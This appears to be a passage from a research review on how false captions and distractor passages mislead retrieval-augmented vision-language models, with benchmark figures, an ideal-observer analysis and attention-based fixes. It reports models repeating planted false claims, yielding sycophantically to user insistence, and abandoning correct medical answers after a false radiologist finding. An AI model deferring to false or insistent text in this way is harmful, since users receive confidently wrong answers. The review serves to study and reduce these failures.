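A model that ignored the photograph and picked a caption at random would be right 50% of the time with one false caption, 17% with five and 5% with 20. All four models did better than this, so they were using the photograph or some other clue. The paper's results without captions imply that the models were right about 68% to 75% of the time from the photograph alone. With one false caption, retrieval helped or at least did no harm. With five, every model did worse than it would have without any captions, even though one of the captions was true.

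### Blurred photographs

A blurred photograph makes false captions more harmful. Basavaraj and Chandel measured this by comparing the cost of the false captions at two levels of blur:

I = [acc(σ, k) − acc(σ, 0)] − [acc(0, k) − acc(0, 0)],

where acc is accuracy, σ is the strength of the blur and k is the number of false captions. If blur made no difference to the captions' effect, I would be zero. A negative value means that the two problems together cost more than the sum of their separate effects.

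With 20 false captions and heavy blur (16 pixels, on images 640 pixels along the longer side), InternVL3's value was −0.43. Twenty false captions lowered its accuracy by 44 points when the photograph was clear and by about 87 when it was blurred. When the photograph was blurred but the caption was true, InternVL3 answered 97% of questions correctly, more than with a clear photograph, presumably because it copied the caption.

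The extra loss was smaller for the other models, at 33 points for Qwen2-VL, 24 for LLaVA-1.6 and 17 for the smallest LLaVA model. This is because they had already lost more accuracy than InternVL3 with clear photographs, not because they are more robust to blur. The published figures imply that all four models ended between about 5% and 10% accuracy, close to the 5% that random picking would give. Without a usable photograph, a model has little basis for choosing among 21 captions that differ in a single claim.

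### Newer models

Most of the models above are at least a year old. The newest one with a published result of this kind is Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Basavaraj and Chandel tested on 500 of their questions. It answered 96.8% correctly when given a true caption and 60.2% when given a single false caption instead. With the false caption, 33.8% of its answers repeated the false claim. InternVL3 8B, a much smaller model, answered 54% correctly with a single false caption on the full set of 2,000 questions.

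The 36.6-point fall overstates the harm done by the false caption, because the model also lost the true caption. No photograph-only score is available for Gemini 3.8 Flash, so it is unclear how much of the fall comes from that loss. The share of answers that repeat the false claim is better evidence of the harm, but the prompt encouraged the model to trust the captions by requiring a single word or phrase, giving no option to decline and not warning that captions might be wrong. Basavaraj and Chandel also note that nobody can exactly reproduce a run through a commercial interface.

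Results for later Claude models come from a related test without retrieval. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) tested four Claude models on yes-or-no questions about medical images. After answering, each model received a false finding and answered again. Claude Opus 5 abandoned 10 of its 13 correct answers when the finding came as a sentence attributed to a radiologist, but only one when the same finding came from an image-analysis tool that the model had called.

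In 16 of 18 cases, Claude Opus 5 gave the same answer whether the tool returned a true finding or a false one, so it may have been ignoring the tool rather than judging its output. Its resistance to false tool results may therefore be less encouraging than it looks, even though the tool is the closer analogue of a retrieved document. The older Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned 15 of 18 correct answers after the false tool result. The study began with only 20 images per model, and Roy and colleagues describe it as a pilot and caution against treating its exact rates as estimates.

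As of early December 2026, there seem to be no published tests of how distractors affect GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4 in retrieval-augmented visual question answering. Some recent benchmarks include fairly new models but do not isolate this effect. In *Beyond Entity Recognition*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on questions that need close attention to pictures. Without documents, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 57.1%. Accuracy exceeded 90% with gold evidence. The benchmark also allows retrieval from a fixed collection or the web, but no condition adds known distractors to the gold evidence.

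### A smaller loss with long documents

The losses were much smaller in *MUDDLE*, where the source document was always in the prompt. The table gives the accuracy of three recent models.

| Model | Source only | 2 hard negatives | 2 random documents | 4 hard negatives | 4 random documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 76.3% | 73.7% | 76.7% | 70.7% | 74.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 73.3% | 71.1% | 72.2% | 72.6% | 71.1% |
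| Grok 4.3 | 74.4% | 73.3% | 72.6% | 68.2% | 70.7% |

Four hard negatives lowered GPT-5 Mini's accuracy by 5.6 points, or 15 of the 270 questions. Four random documents of similar length lowered it by 1.5 points, or four questions. When the researchers pooled the results for two and four documents, the gap between hard negatives and random documents was statistically significant (p = 0.016), meaning that a gap at least that large would occur about 1.6% of the time if topic made no difference.

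The evidence for an effect of topic is weaker in the other two models. Gemini 3.5 Flash hardly changed, and it did slightly better with four hard negatives than with four random documents. Grok 4.3 lost 6.2 points with four hard negatives but also 3.7 with four random documents, so length may account for much of its decline.

### Why the losses differ so much

GPT-5 lost 13.6 points in VLM-DeflectionBench when given two distractors, while GPT-5 Mini, a smaller model from the same family, lost 2.6 points in *MUDDLE* when given two hard negatives. Model strength cannot explain this difference, since the smaller model lost less, so the distractors and the questions must account for most of the gap. Model strength also cannot explain why Gemini 3.8 Flash repeated a false caption on a third of the questions in GIB-200K.

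The most important factor is probably the claim a distractor makes. A hard negative in MUDDLE does not contradict the source, whereas a false caption in GIB-200K gives a specific wrong answer about the object in the question. The distractors in VLM-DeflectionBench fall somewhere between the two, since most are true passages about other subjects but some may contain a figure that looks like an answer, as the Carrow article does.

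In a text-only experiment reported in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) gave three small language models the same questions with different evidence. The models abstained reliably when the evidence was missing. When one passage had been edited to support a wrong answer, they still answered 41.6% of the questions, despite an explicit instruction to abstain if necessary, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted name.

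The same contrast appears with images. In *MoGround* (2026), adding an irrelevant caption made InternVL3 8B get 3.4% of the questions wrong that it had answered correctly from the image alone. In GIB-200K, the same model abandoned 34.8% of its correct answers for the document's claim when the caption was false. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because the GIB-200K figure starts from answers the model gave with a true caption, some of which it could not have given from the photograph alone. But this is unlikely to explain all of the tenfold difference.

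Accuracy losses also depend on the questions. VLM-DeflectionBench removed questions that its four filtering models could answer from memory, so most models have no stored answer to check a distractor against. The filter also kept a question only if at least one of those four models had answered it correctly with gold evidence. There is no sign that this inflated their losses, which at 14 to 17 points are typical of the whole group.

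Another difference is that the distractor tests in *MUDDLE* used only text, so its models had to find the right document but did not have to match it to a photograph. Identifying the subject of a photograph is another step at which a model can be misled by a look-alike. The results for each source in VLM-DeflectionBench only partly support this explanation. With distractors, Claude Opus 4 lost a quarter of its correct answers on InfoSeek, where each question comes with a photograph, and a tenth on WebQA, where the questions are text. But it lost almost none on Encyclopedic-VQA, which also uses photographs.

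The proportion of false evidence differs too. In the most extreme setting of the GIB-200K test, 20 of 21 captions are false, and the model cannot rule them out by their style or source. Four hard negatives in MUDDLE are long documents with their own titles and subjects, so the model has many ways to distinguish them from the source document. Neither result predicts how much accuracy an ordinary search system would lose, because its distractors vary more than the captions and are often closer to the question than a whole document on the same topic.

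### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination rate that counts every wrong answer is a poor measure of how often distractors mislead a model. GPT-5 answered 25.5% of the questions wrongly with distractors present, but it also answered 12.6% wrongly with gold evidence alone. The 12.9-point rise is a better estimate of the harm, though it is a net figure. If some answers went from wrong to right when distractors were added, the distractors spoiled more answers than the rise shows.

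The rate also combines answers copied from distractors with other errors. Better filtering would prevent the copying, but it would not help a model that misreads the right paragraph. Moratelli and colleagues could estimate the share of copied answers by checking how many wrong answers appear in the distractors.

GIB-200K makes that check easy because every answer comes from a fixed list. Basavaraj and Chandel found that when captions were false, the models' wrong answers almost always repeated one of those captions. When the images were blurred and had no captions, the models made other kinds of errors. Basavaraj and Chandel did not compare their automatic labels with human judgements, but the labels connect the errors to the distractors much more closely than an error total can.

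*MUDDLE* tells models to reply "Not answerable" if the documents lack the answer, but scores any refusal as incorrect. GPT-5 Mini's 5.6-point loss in accuracy could therefore come from false answers, refusals or both, so it doesn't show whether the model hallucinated more.

Systems can differ mainly in how often they refuse to answer. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), three commercial text-only systems were right on 97% to 98% of the questions they answered, but one declined 11.1% of all questions and another declined 0.2%.

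### Judges and single runs

Both VLM-DeflectionBench and *MUDDLE* use a language model to mark answers. In VLM-DeflectionBench, people checked GPT-4o's marks on 100 responses from each of four models, split evenly across the four conditions. That gives only 25 responses per model in each condition, too few to show whether the judge makes more mistakes in one condition than another. If it marked cautious answers too harshly, the error would grow wherever distractors made a model more cautious. Such errors are very unlikely to account for GPT-5's fall of 13.6 points, but they could easily hide or create a change as small as the 0.7 points in Claude Opus 4's hallucination rate.

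The judge matters more in MUDDLE, where the effects are small. MUDDLE used GPT-5.4 Nano at its lowest reasoning setting as the judge. By that judge's marks, four hard negatives lowered GPT-5 Mini's accuracy by 5.6 points, but the share of answers that matched the reference exactly was 44.8% both with and without them. Exact matching rejects correct answers that are worded differently. But the whole decline is among answers that needed a judgement about wording or meaning, so a second judge would be a useful check.

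Each benchmark also ran every question only once per condition, and a model may answer differently the next time. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, about 1% to 3% of question outcomes changed between repeated runs. If that rate applied to MUDDLE, 3 to 8 of its 270 answers would change, some for the better and some for the worse. That is small compared with GPT-5 Mini's loss of 15 questions with four hard negatives, but similar in size to its loss of four with random documents.

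VLM-DeflectionBench has 2,775 samples, so sampling error would usually shift an accuracy figure by no more than about two points. The true margin is wider because many samples share a question, but it is still too small to explain a typical loss of 16 points. It is also too small to explain the gap of about 9 points between the two published accuracy figures for Claude Opus 4, which looks more like a difference in settings or an error in the table. Keye-1.5 8B has a similar gap, with 47.6% in the main results and 56.0% in the breakdown by source. Until the published figures are reconciled, the losses for these two models are uncertain by about 8 or 9 points, and small differences in rank between models mean little.

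## Why does a wrong passage override what the image shows?

A model may follow a false passage over a photograph because the passage is stronger evidence. If the photograph is blurred and the passage gives a definite answer, following the passage is reasonable, even though the answer is wrong. A model may also give text too much weight relative to what it can tell from the image. Researchers cannot distinguish these explanations using accuracy alone, because the answer is wrong in both cases.

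### Textual and visual distractors

Moratelli and colleagues compared text and images as distractors on 530 questions with textual gold evidence and 266 with visual gold evidence. Each cell below gives the percentages of questions answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined, in that order.

| Model | Gold evidence | Visual distractors | Textual distractors | Both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
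| Keye-1.5 8B | Text | 82.1 / 15.2 / 2.7 | 82.5 / 14.2 / 3.3 | 80.1 / 16.6 / 3.3 |
| Keye-1.5 8B | Image | 9.4 / 71.4 / 19.2 | 0.9 / 16.3 / 82.8 | 1.0 / 16.5 / 82.5 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | Text | 69.4 / 7.0 / 23.6 | 53.8 / 6.8 / 39.4 | 60.2 / 8.3 / 31.5 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | Image | 3.8 / 3.0 / 93.2 | 1.1 / 1.5 / 97.4 | 0.8 / 1.1 / 98.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Text | 84.3 / 6.0 / 9.6 | 80.8 / 6.2 / 13.0 | 82.8 / 7.4 / 9.8 |
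| Claude Opus 4 | Image | 35.3 / 13.9 / 50.8 | 28.9 / 7.9 / 63.2 | 18.8 / 8.3 / 72.9 |

Visual distractors seem to do little harm when the gold evidence is text, since Keye and Claude still answered more than 80% of those questions correctly. When the gold evidence was an image, textual distractors left Keye and Mistral with about 1% accuracy.

The figures from Moratelli and colleagues support a weaker claim than their conclusion that misleading text overrides correct visual evidence. Keye and Mistral already failed on most of these questions when the distractors were images, so their accuracy could not fall much further. When the distractors were text instead, Keye's wrong answers fell from 71.4% to 16.3% and its refusals rose from 19.2% to 82.8%. If the text had misled Keye, its wrong answers should have become more common. Keye may instead have looked for an answer only in the passages,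 found none and followed the instruction to abstain.

Most of these images are also retrieved evidence rather than photographs supplied by a user. At most 45 of the 266 questions can come from MRAG-Bench. The rest come from WebQA and MMDocRAG, whose questions are text only.

QIMG-7 shows a larger gap between the effects of false text and polluted images. With GPT-4o mini answering and no defence, false text cut the score for factual support from about 0.90 to 0.48, a loss of 42.4 points. Three methods of choosing which evidence to trust reduced the loss to between 9.3 and 15.1 points. Polluted images changed the average score by at most 2.6 points in any of the four systems.

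However, text alone is enough to answer QIMG-7's questions. Given true passages, GPT-4o mini scored 0.920 without an image and 0.904 with a true one. Because a true image adds no support, replacing it with a false one is unlikely to remove much. Eletter and colleagues call this setting "text-first" and limit their conclusion to it.

Irrelevant text can also distract models more than irrelevant images do. In *Is Your (Reasoning) Multimodal Language Model Vulnerable Toward Distractions?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) added distractions to school science questions without using retrieval. All 15 models with complete results lost more accuracy from an added hint than from an added picture. GPT-4o lost 2.0 points from the hint and 0.5 from the picture. The pattern weakened when the distraction was added alongside a hint or picture already in the question. In those cases, seven of the 15 models,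 including GPT-4o, lost more from the extra picture.

### False text beside a clear photograph

To test whether text can override an image that a model has understood, researchers need questions that the model can answer from the image. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, began with 920 multiple-choice questions about photographs that all 11 of their models answered correctly. Their benchmark, ConText-VQA, adds a message with an argument for a wrong option. For example, a photograph of a bird in flight comes with an argument that the bird is sitting with its wings folded.

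A single message lowered average accuracy by 48.2 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro still answered 84.6% of the questions correctly, while GPT-4o mini answered only 16.3% correctly. Zhang and colleagues had switched off the models' thinking modes, so the results may not apply to models that reason at length before answering.

ConText-VQA involves no retrieval; the false text comes from the user, so the test also measures deference to the user. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 26.4% when the message simply repeated the false claim, but stayed between 79.6% and 87.4% when the message gave arguments, claimed expertise or appealed to emotion. Repetition adds no evidence about the photograph, so GPT-4o was probably yielding to insistence. A retrieved passage puts less of this pressure on a model. In the medical test by Roy and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 likewise gave way far more often to a radiologist's statement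 than to a tool's output.

Lai and Huang (2026), in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, studied text presented as outside evidence instead of as the user's opinion. They call it "contextual sycophancy" when such text overrides the image. Their test has no retrieval either, since each image comes with one sentence that Gemini 3 Flash wrote in advance. Half of the 998 images show scenes that defy common sense, and the false sentence supports the answer that common sense suggests.

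On these strange images, GPT-5.1 answered 26.3% of questions correctly without text and 7.9% with the false sentence. Lai and Huang then split the task into two steps. GPT-5.1 first described the image without access to the sentence, and a second call compared the description with the sentence. Accuracy rose to 84.2%, so the model could extract the information it needed from most of the images. Hiding the sentence accounts for only part of this gain, since accuracy was still 63.7% when the sentence was visible during both steps.

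GPT-5.1's collapse was unusual, since the other five models did better with the image and the false sentence than with the image alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 8.6% to 52.3%. Lai and Huang suggest that even a false sentence can help a model interpret an odd scene. But only the prompt with the sentence told models to prioritize the image, so that instruction may explain some of the improvement.

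The wording of the false text also mattered. GPT-5.1's accuracy rose to 48.3%, well above its score with no text, when the false sentence was less definite. When GPT-4o wrote the false sentences for 100 of the strange images, GPT-5.1 scored 68.0%. The 7.9% figure therefore comes from one model and one style of false text, and other false passages may do much less harm.

### The same passage as text or as a picture

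Models might favour text simply because of its format. Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, tested 13 models by presenting the same passage either as ordinary text or as a picture of that text. Each passage contradicted an answer that the model had consistently given from memory. The researchers compared how often the model followed the passage in each format:

G = 100 × (F_image − F_text) / (F_image + F_text),

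where F is the share of questions on which the model gave the passage's answer every time in three attempts. A positive G means that the model followed the picture more often.

On each of two datasets, nine of the 13 models followed the picture more often than the text. Most of the differences were small, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the picture 2.5 times as often as the text on one dataset. The two LLaVA models followed the text more often on both datasets. A general preference for the text format therefore cannot explain why models follow false passages over images.

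When a text and a picture supported different false answers, their order often decided which one the model followed. InternVL3 8B had a G of −93 when the picture came first and +59 when the text came first, so it favoured whichever source came last. Reversing the order changed the preferred source for eight models on one dataset and six on the other. *Same evidence, different judgments* (2026) raises a similar concern about natural images paired with descriptions. If a test always uses the same prompt template, apparent reliance on text may partly reflect the text's position.

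The main tests by Lee, Yoon and Kim involve no retrieval, but they also ran a small test with 170 questions and ready-made sets of passages. When the gold passage was in the middle of nine textual distractors, turning it into an image raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for word overlap with the reference answer by 6.59 points.

A passage shown as an image states its answer as directly as the same passage given as text. With a photograph, the model must first recognise the relevant object, colour or position, so the photograph is weaker evidence when recognition is difficult. This explanation fits a finding in *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) that, in a counting task, models stopped correcting a false number in the prompt as the number of objects in the image grew.

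### How an ideal observer combines evidence

Basavaraj and Chandel tried to separate weak image evidence from excessive reliance on text. They compared four models with an ideal observer, a standard from research on human perception that combines two sources of evidence according to how strongly each supports an answer.

Suppose again that a photograph shows a red bus and a caption calls it orange. Let a be the image's answer, red, and b the caption's answer, orange. The model's preference between them is the log-odds,

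LO = ln(P(b) / P(a)).

A value of zero means that the model finds both answers equally likely. Positive values favour the caption and negative values favour the image.

The ideal observer assumes that, once the true answer is known, the image and the text provide independent evidence. Bayes' rule then gives

P(y | I, T) ∝ P(I | y) · P(T | y) · P(y)

for an answer y, an image I and a text T. Dividing the expression for orange by the one for red gives the odds as a product of three ratios, one each for the image, the text and the initial preference. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, which leads to the prediction

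LO(I, T) − LO(∅) = [LO(I) − LO(∅)] + [LO(T) − LO(∅)].

Here ∅ means that the model has neither source. Basavaraj and Chandel measured each term by asking the same two-option question with different inputs:

- LO(∅) comes from a blank grey image without a caption. It shows whether the model already prefers one of the words.
- LO(I) comes from the photograph without a caption.
- LO(T) comes from the false caption with a blank grey image.
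- LO(I, T) comes from the photograph and the false caption together.

They averaged each result over both orders of the two options and repeated the test at three levels of blur. Writing x_I and x_T for the two bracketed terms and y for the left-hand side of the prediction, they then fitted

y = w_I x_I + w_T x_T.

An ideal observer has w_I = w_T = 1. If w_T is larger than w_I, the model gives text too much weight relative to its own reading of the image. When the photograph is unreadable, x_I is close to zero, so a model that relies on a clear caption does not count as biased.

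LLaVA-1.6 7B has fitted weights of 0.63 for the image and 0.78 for the text. Suppose that it has no initial preference, that the photograph gives x_I = −2.2, and that the caption gives x_T = +2.0. On its own, the photograph favours red by about 9 to 1, and the caption favours orange by about 7.4 to 1. An ideal observer adds the two numbers:

−2.2 + 2.0 = −0.2.

The result is negative, so the observer chooses red, with a probability of about 55%. LLaVA's weights reverse the decision:

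0.63 × (−2.2) + 0.78 × 2.0 = −1.39 + 1.56 = +0.17.

The model now gives orange a probability of about 54%. With InternVL3 8B's weights, the same evidence gives −0.76, or a 68% probability of red.

### What the fitted weights show

The table gives the weights for all four models. The break-even column is w_I / w_T, the ratio of text to image evidence strength above which a model chooses the text's answer. The Trust Index is the geometric mean of the models' odds of choosing the text's answer when the sources conflict, so values above 1 indicate a preference for text.

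| Model | Image weight | Text weight | Text weight / image weight | Break-even | Trust Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 8B | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 1.47 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 1.07 | 0.58 |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 0.63 | 0.78 | 1.23 | 0.81 | 3.72 |
| LLaVA-Interleave 0.5B | 0.59 | 0.78 | 1.32 | 0.76 | 2.71 |

LLaVA-1.6 follows the text over the image once the text is about 81% as strong as the image, whereas InternVL3 does so only when the text is nearly one and a half times as strong. All eight weights are below 1, so when both sources are present, each affects the models less than expected from its effect in isolation.

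Noise in x_I and x_T would make an ordinary regression underestimate the weights. Basavaraj and Chandel corrected for this by using the two option orders as repeated measurements, and their method recovered known weights from simulated data. The blank grey image is a less certain part of the design. A model may respond differently to a caption beside an empty picture than to a caption with no picture, which would distort the measured strength of the text.

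Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) provide independent support for the additive rule in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*. They gave four other small open-weight models 2,765 questions with conflicting passages and images, again without retrieval. They weakened the images by blurring them and the passages by replacing random words. They fitted the weights on inputs with at most one source weakened, then used them to predict the models' preferences on new questions with both sources weakened.

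The weighted sum explained 69% to 86% of the variation in those preferences, depending on the model. A rule that always follows the more confident source explained only 45% to 61%, which suggests that the models blend the evidence instead of choosing one source. Allowing the effect of the text to depend on the image barely improved the fit.

These results also explain how a model can follow text while giving images more weight. With InternVL3's weights, image evidence of −2.2 contributes −1.98 and text evidence of +4.0 contributes +2.44, so the model follows the text. A sentence that names the answer can easily be stronger evidence than a photograph that leaves some doubt. Barua and colleagues therefore attribute much of what earlier researchers called "blind faith in text" to the strength of the textual evidence, which a model's weights can amplify or offset.

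### Following the text or preferring a word

Basavaraj and Chandel use flip pairs, in which the image and the caption swap answers. These pairs help distinguish whether a model is following the text or just prefers a word such as "orange". The table gives the results for 816 pairs and the Grounding Illusion Score, which measures how often a false caption reverses a correct answer.

| Model | Follows the text both times | Follows the image both times | Gives the same answer both times | Grounding Illusion Score |
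|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 8B | 15% | 52% | 33% | 34.8% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 18% | 47% | 35% | 47.9% |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 41% | 19% | 41% | 62.3% |
| LLaVA-Interleave 0.5B | 56% | 16% | 28% | 71.4% |

LLaVA-1.6 gave the same answer to both items in a pair about as often as it followed the text in both. A test that used only one item from each pair would count about half of these same-answer cases as text-following, because the repeated answer agrees with the text in one item and with the image in the other. Basavaraj and Chandel write that such a test would count all of them, which overstates the problem. It would put LLaVA-1.6's rate of text-following at roughly 61%, compared with 41% when the model has to follow the text both times.

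Even when a model uses both the image and the text, its initial preference for a word can decide the answer if the two sources nearly cancel out. In the earlier example, LLaVA-1.6's weighted evidence favoured the caption by 0.17. Suppose the model also starts with a preference of 0.5 for "orange". For the red bus with the orange caption, the total is 0.17 + 0.5 = 0.67 in favour of the caption, so the model answers "orange". For the orange bus with the red caption, the preference counts against the caption, so the total is 0.17 − 0.5 = −0.33, which favours the image, and the model answers "orange" again.

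### Correct answers that do not survive a false caption

The Grounding Illusion Score starts with questions that a model answers correctly when it has the photograph and a true caption. It then measures how often the model switches to the false claim when the caption changes:

GIS = P(follows the text in conflict | correct with the true caption).

Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 34.1%, almost the same as InternVL3, although Gemini was far more recent and the only proprietary model in the test.

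A model may recognise the colour of a bus in the image and still give up that answer when the caption disagrees, although the score's name suggests that the original answers did not come from the image. Some probably came from the true caption, but the models' accuracy without captions shows that they often abandon answers they can get from the image. LLaVA-1.6 answered about 75% of questions correctly from the photograph alone, but only 32% when it also had a false caption. The false caption therefore made it lose a correct answer on at least 43% of the questions.

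InternVL3 was no better at answering from the photograph alone, with about 73% accuracy, but it kept 54% accuracy when given the false caption. Its advantage must therefore come mainly from how it handles the conflict between image and caption. It may weigh the image more heavily, as its fitted weights suggest, or it may be more confident in what it recognises, which plain accuracy does not measure.

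### Where text does not dominate

InternVL3 and Qwen2-VL tend to favour the image in GIB-200K, so a preference for text is not universal. The preference can also change with the task. In tests by Barua and colleagues, Qwen3.5 4B favoured the image for questions about scanned documents and the text for questions about real-world scenes. A mild blur made it favour the text for documents too, presumably because the small print became hard to read.

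*Which Source Wins?* (2026) also found that models' response to a less reliable source depended on the task. On arithmetic problems, five of six open-weight models moved away from degraded text more strongly than from a degraded image. When a chart conflicted with a written report, all six moved away from a degraded chart more strongly than from a degraded report. Two closed-weight models, GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash, showed the same pattern with charts.

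The weights in GIB-200K come from four small open-weight models with at most 8 billion parameters, three of which Basavaraj and Chandel ran in compressed 4-bit form. They could not calculate weights for Gemini 3.8 Flash because its interface does not provide the necessary probabilities. The captions always came after the image in the prompt, and order strongly affected the models that Lee, Yoon and Kim tested, so some of the apparent weight on text may be weight on whatever comes last. The fitted weights describe only the models' answers and don't show what happens inside the models, including where their attention goes.

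The image may not show the answer to a knowledge question, as it would for a question about the colour of a bus. For the height of the Aldmere dam, x_I is close to zero, so a counterfactual passage would win with any positive text weight unless the model remembered the true height or had the gold passage. The photograph helps against the Carrow article only if the model first uses it to decide which reservoir the article describes. The ideal-observer test does not measure that step, because its images and captions give competing answers to the same question.

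## Does retrieved text draw a model's attention away from the image?

Adding passages to a prompt lowers the share of attention a vision-language model gives to the image, even when the passages are accurate. It is less certain that this shift causes wrong answers, and the shift cannot fully explain why misleading passages do more harm than accurate ones.

### What attention weights measure

A vision-language model splits its input into tokens, which are pieces of text or patches of the image. In each layer, it updates a token by mixing in information from earlier tokens, and attention weights set the proportions of the mixture. The model gives each token j a relevance score s_j and converts the scores into weights:

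A_j = e^(s_j) / Σ_k e^(s_k).

The weights add up to 1, and the image's share is the sum of the weights on image tokens. Each layer computes several sets of weights in parallel, in units called heads, so published shares are usually averages.

Because total attention is fixed, extra text lowers the image's share almost automatically. Suppose the terms e^(s_j) sum to 60 for the image and 40 for the question, giving the image a 60% share. A passage that adds 50 cuts that share to 60/150, or 40%, although no image token's score has changed and the model still attends most to the same part of the picture. A smaller share is therefore weak evidence that the model has stopped using the image properly.

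High attention does not guarantee influence either. Kang, Kim and colleagues found in *See What You Are Told* that some irrelevant image tokens, mostly in the background, consistently receive high attention, yet masking them has little effect on performance.

### Less attention to the image, even with good passages

Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When RAG Hurts*, compared models' attention with and without retrieved text. They used passages that the datasets label as relevant, so that poor retrieval would not explain the results. On OK-VQA, a set of questions about photographs that require outside knowledge, adding a passage lowered attention to image tokens in the last layer by 12.1% to 41.1%, depending on the model.

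The attention that remained on the image also shifted from the object in question towards the background. Dilution alone would not cause this shift, so it is the more informative finding, but the evidence is a set of example heat maps rather than a measurement across the dataset. Zhao and colleagues call the two changes together "attention distraction" and use it to explain why models miss some questions that they answer correctly without documents.

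Such losses are the exception. On Encyclopedic-VQA, the passages raised LLaVA-1.5 7B's accuracy from 17.6% to 53.9%. Because the losses occur with good passages, attention distraction is a drawback of added text in general, and it doesn't explain why a false sentence should do more harm than a true one of the same length.

OK-VQA counts a passage as relevant if it contains the answer's wording, even if the passage is about something else, so its relevance labels are less reliable than those in Encyclopedic-VQA and InfoSeek.

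### Repeating the question

If lost attention to the image causes errors, restoring it should correct them. Zhao and colleagues tried this with MAD-RAG, a method that changes how a model runs without retraining it. Their ordinary prompt places the question between the image and the passages. A token can use only what comes before it, so the question's tokens cannot take in anything from the passages. MAD-RAG repeats the question after them:

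[I, Q_I, C, Q_C],

where I is the image, C is the retrieved text, and Q_I and Q_C are the two copies of the question. In every layer, MAD-RAG then mixes the attention outputs O of the two copies:

Ô(Q_C) = α · O(Q_I) + (1 − α) · O(Q_C).

The main tests used α = 0.5, so if the first copy gives the image 70% of its attention and the second gives it 30%, the mixture gives it 50%. The passages get half the share they get in the second copy, because the first copy cannot attend to them.

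MAD-RAG raised accuracy by up to 4.76 points on OK-VQA, 9.20 on Encyclopedic-VQA and 6.18 on InfoSeek, all with LLaVA-1.5 7B, a model from 2023. The newer Qwen3-VL 8B gained 2.2, 6.4 and 3.3 points. The 6.18-point gain on InfoSeek seems to come from comparing three passages without MAD-RAG to one passage with it. With the same number of passages, the gain is about 7 points.

A breakdown on OK-VQA shows which part of the method helped.

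| Position of the question | LLaVA-1.5 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the passages | 65.46% | 63.80% |
| After the passages | 68.17% | 61.92% |
| Both, without mixing | 69.65% | 63.85% |
| Both, with mixing (MAD-RAG) | 70.22% | 64.91% |

For LLaVA, repeating the question produced 4.19 points of the 4.76-point gain. The second copy of the question can take in information from the passages, so the model may have just used the text better. Only mixing directly tests the diagnosis, and it added just 0.57 points for LLaVA and 1.06 for Qwen.

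MAD-RAG also corrected 75% of the OK-VQA questions that LLaVA-1.5 7B had answered correctly without passages but missed with them, compared with 70% on Encyclopedic-VQA and 44% on InfoSeek. Every question in this group started with a wrong answer, so no change to the model could have lowered the score.

The method also made some correct answers wrong. Zhao and colleagues found that in these cases the model's attention had often been on the wrong part of the photograph even without passages. Ordinary RAG had answered correctly by relying on the text, and mixing brought back the misplaced attention.

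### Passages from a real retriever

Zhao and colleagues also tested LLaVA-1.5 7B on InfoSeek with passages that a CLIP retriever had found. Its accuracy without any passages was 8.01%.

| Number of passages | Labelled relevant, ordinary RAG | Labelled relevant, MAD-RAG | CLIP search, ordinary RAG | CLIP search, MAD-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.31% | 50.19% | 24.21% | 27.32% |
| 3 | 44.01% | 51.08% | 15.68% | 22.81% |
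| 5 | 40.46% | 52.00% | 9.86% | 21.20% |

With five passages from the CLIP search, MAD-RAG more than doubled the model's accuracy, to 21.20%. This is its most relevant result for distractors, since the search often misses the right article. But ordinary RAG reached 24.21% with only the top passage, so discarding the other four worked better than rebalancing attention across all five.

Under ordinary RAG, going from one passage to five lowered the score by 14.4 points with the CLIP search and by 2.9 with the relevant passages. Unless the CLIP passages were much longer, most of the 14.4-point loss must come from their content. The gap may slightly overstate the effect of content, because additional relevant passages can repeat the answer and offset some of the loss caused by length.

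### The opposite diagnosis

In *Boosting Knowledge Utilization in Multimodal Large Language Models via Adaptive Logits Fusion*, An, Nie and colleagues (2025) argue that models attend too much to the image and too little to retrieved text. Their evidence, as Zhao and colleagues describe it, is that image tokens receive more attention in early layers than the passage tokens related to the answer. Their method, ALFAR, shifts attention from the image to the passage tokens most relevant to the question. It also adjusts the balance between stored and retrieved knowledge when the model chooses each word.

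Several of the same researchers followed up with *Enhancing Retrieval-Augmented Large Vision Language Models via Knowledge Conflict Mitigation* (An, Nie and colleagues, 2026). Accurate context raised a LLaVA model's accuracy from 39.2% to 65.5%, and they attribute the remaining errors to the model's reliance on stored knowledge. Their method, KCM, raised accuracy to 71.2%. It reduces attention to the image in some heads, but it also switches off some neurons and alters the output scores, so the gain cannot be credited to the change in attention alone.

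The two diagnoses conflict less than they seem to because they use different measurements. Zhao and colleagues compare the image's total share of attention before and after text is added. KCM compares the average weight of an image token with that of a passage token in the same prompt. Suppose that 500 image tokens receive 40% of the attention and 1,500 passage tokens receive 50%. The average image token then gets 2.4 times as much as the average passage token. If the image had 60% before the passages were added, Zhao's group would conclude that it had lost attention, and the KCM group would conclude that it still had too much.

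Zhao and colleagues tested ALFAR on four models and three datasets, using relevant passages. Its accuracy ranged from 5.3 points below ordinary RAG to 2.4 points above, and MAD-RAG scored higher than ALFAR in all 12 comparisons. These results are evidence against ALFAR, but they come from the developers of a rival method, and An and colleagues report large gains in their own tests.

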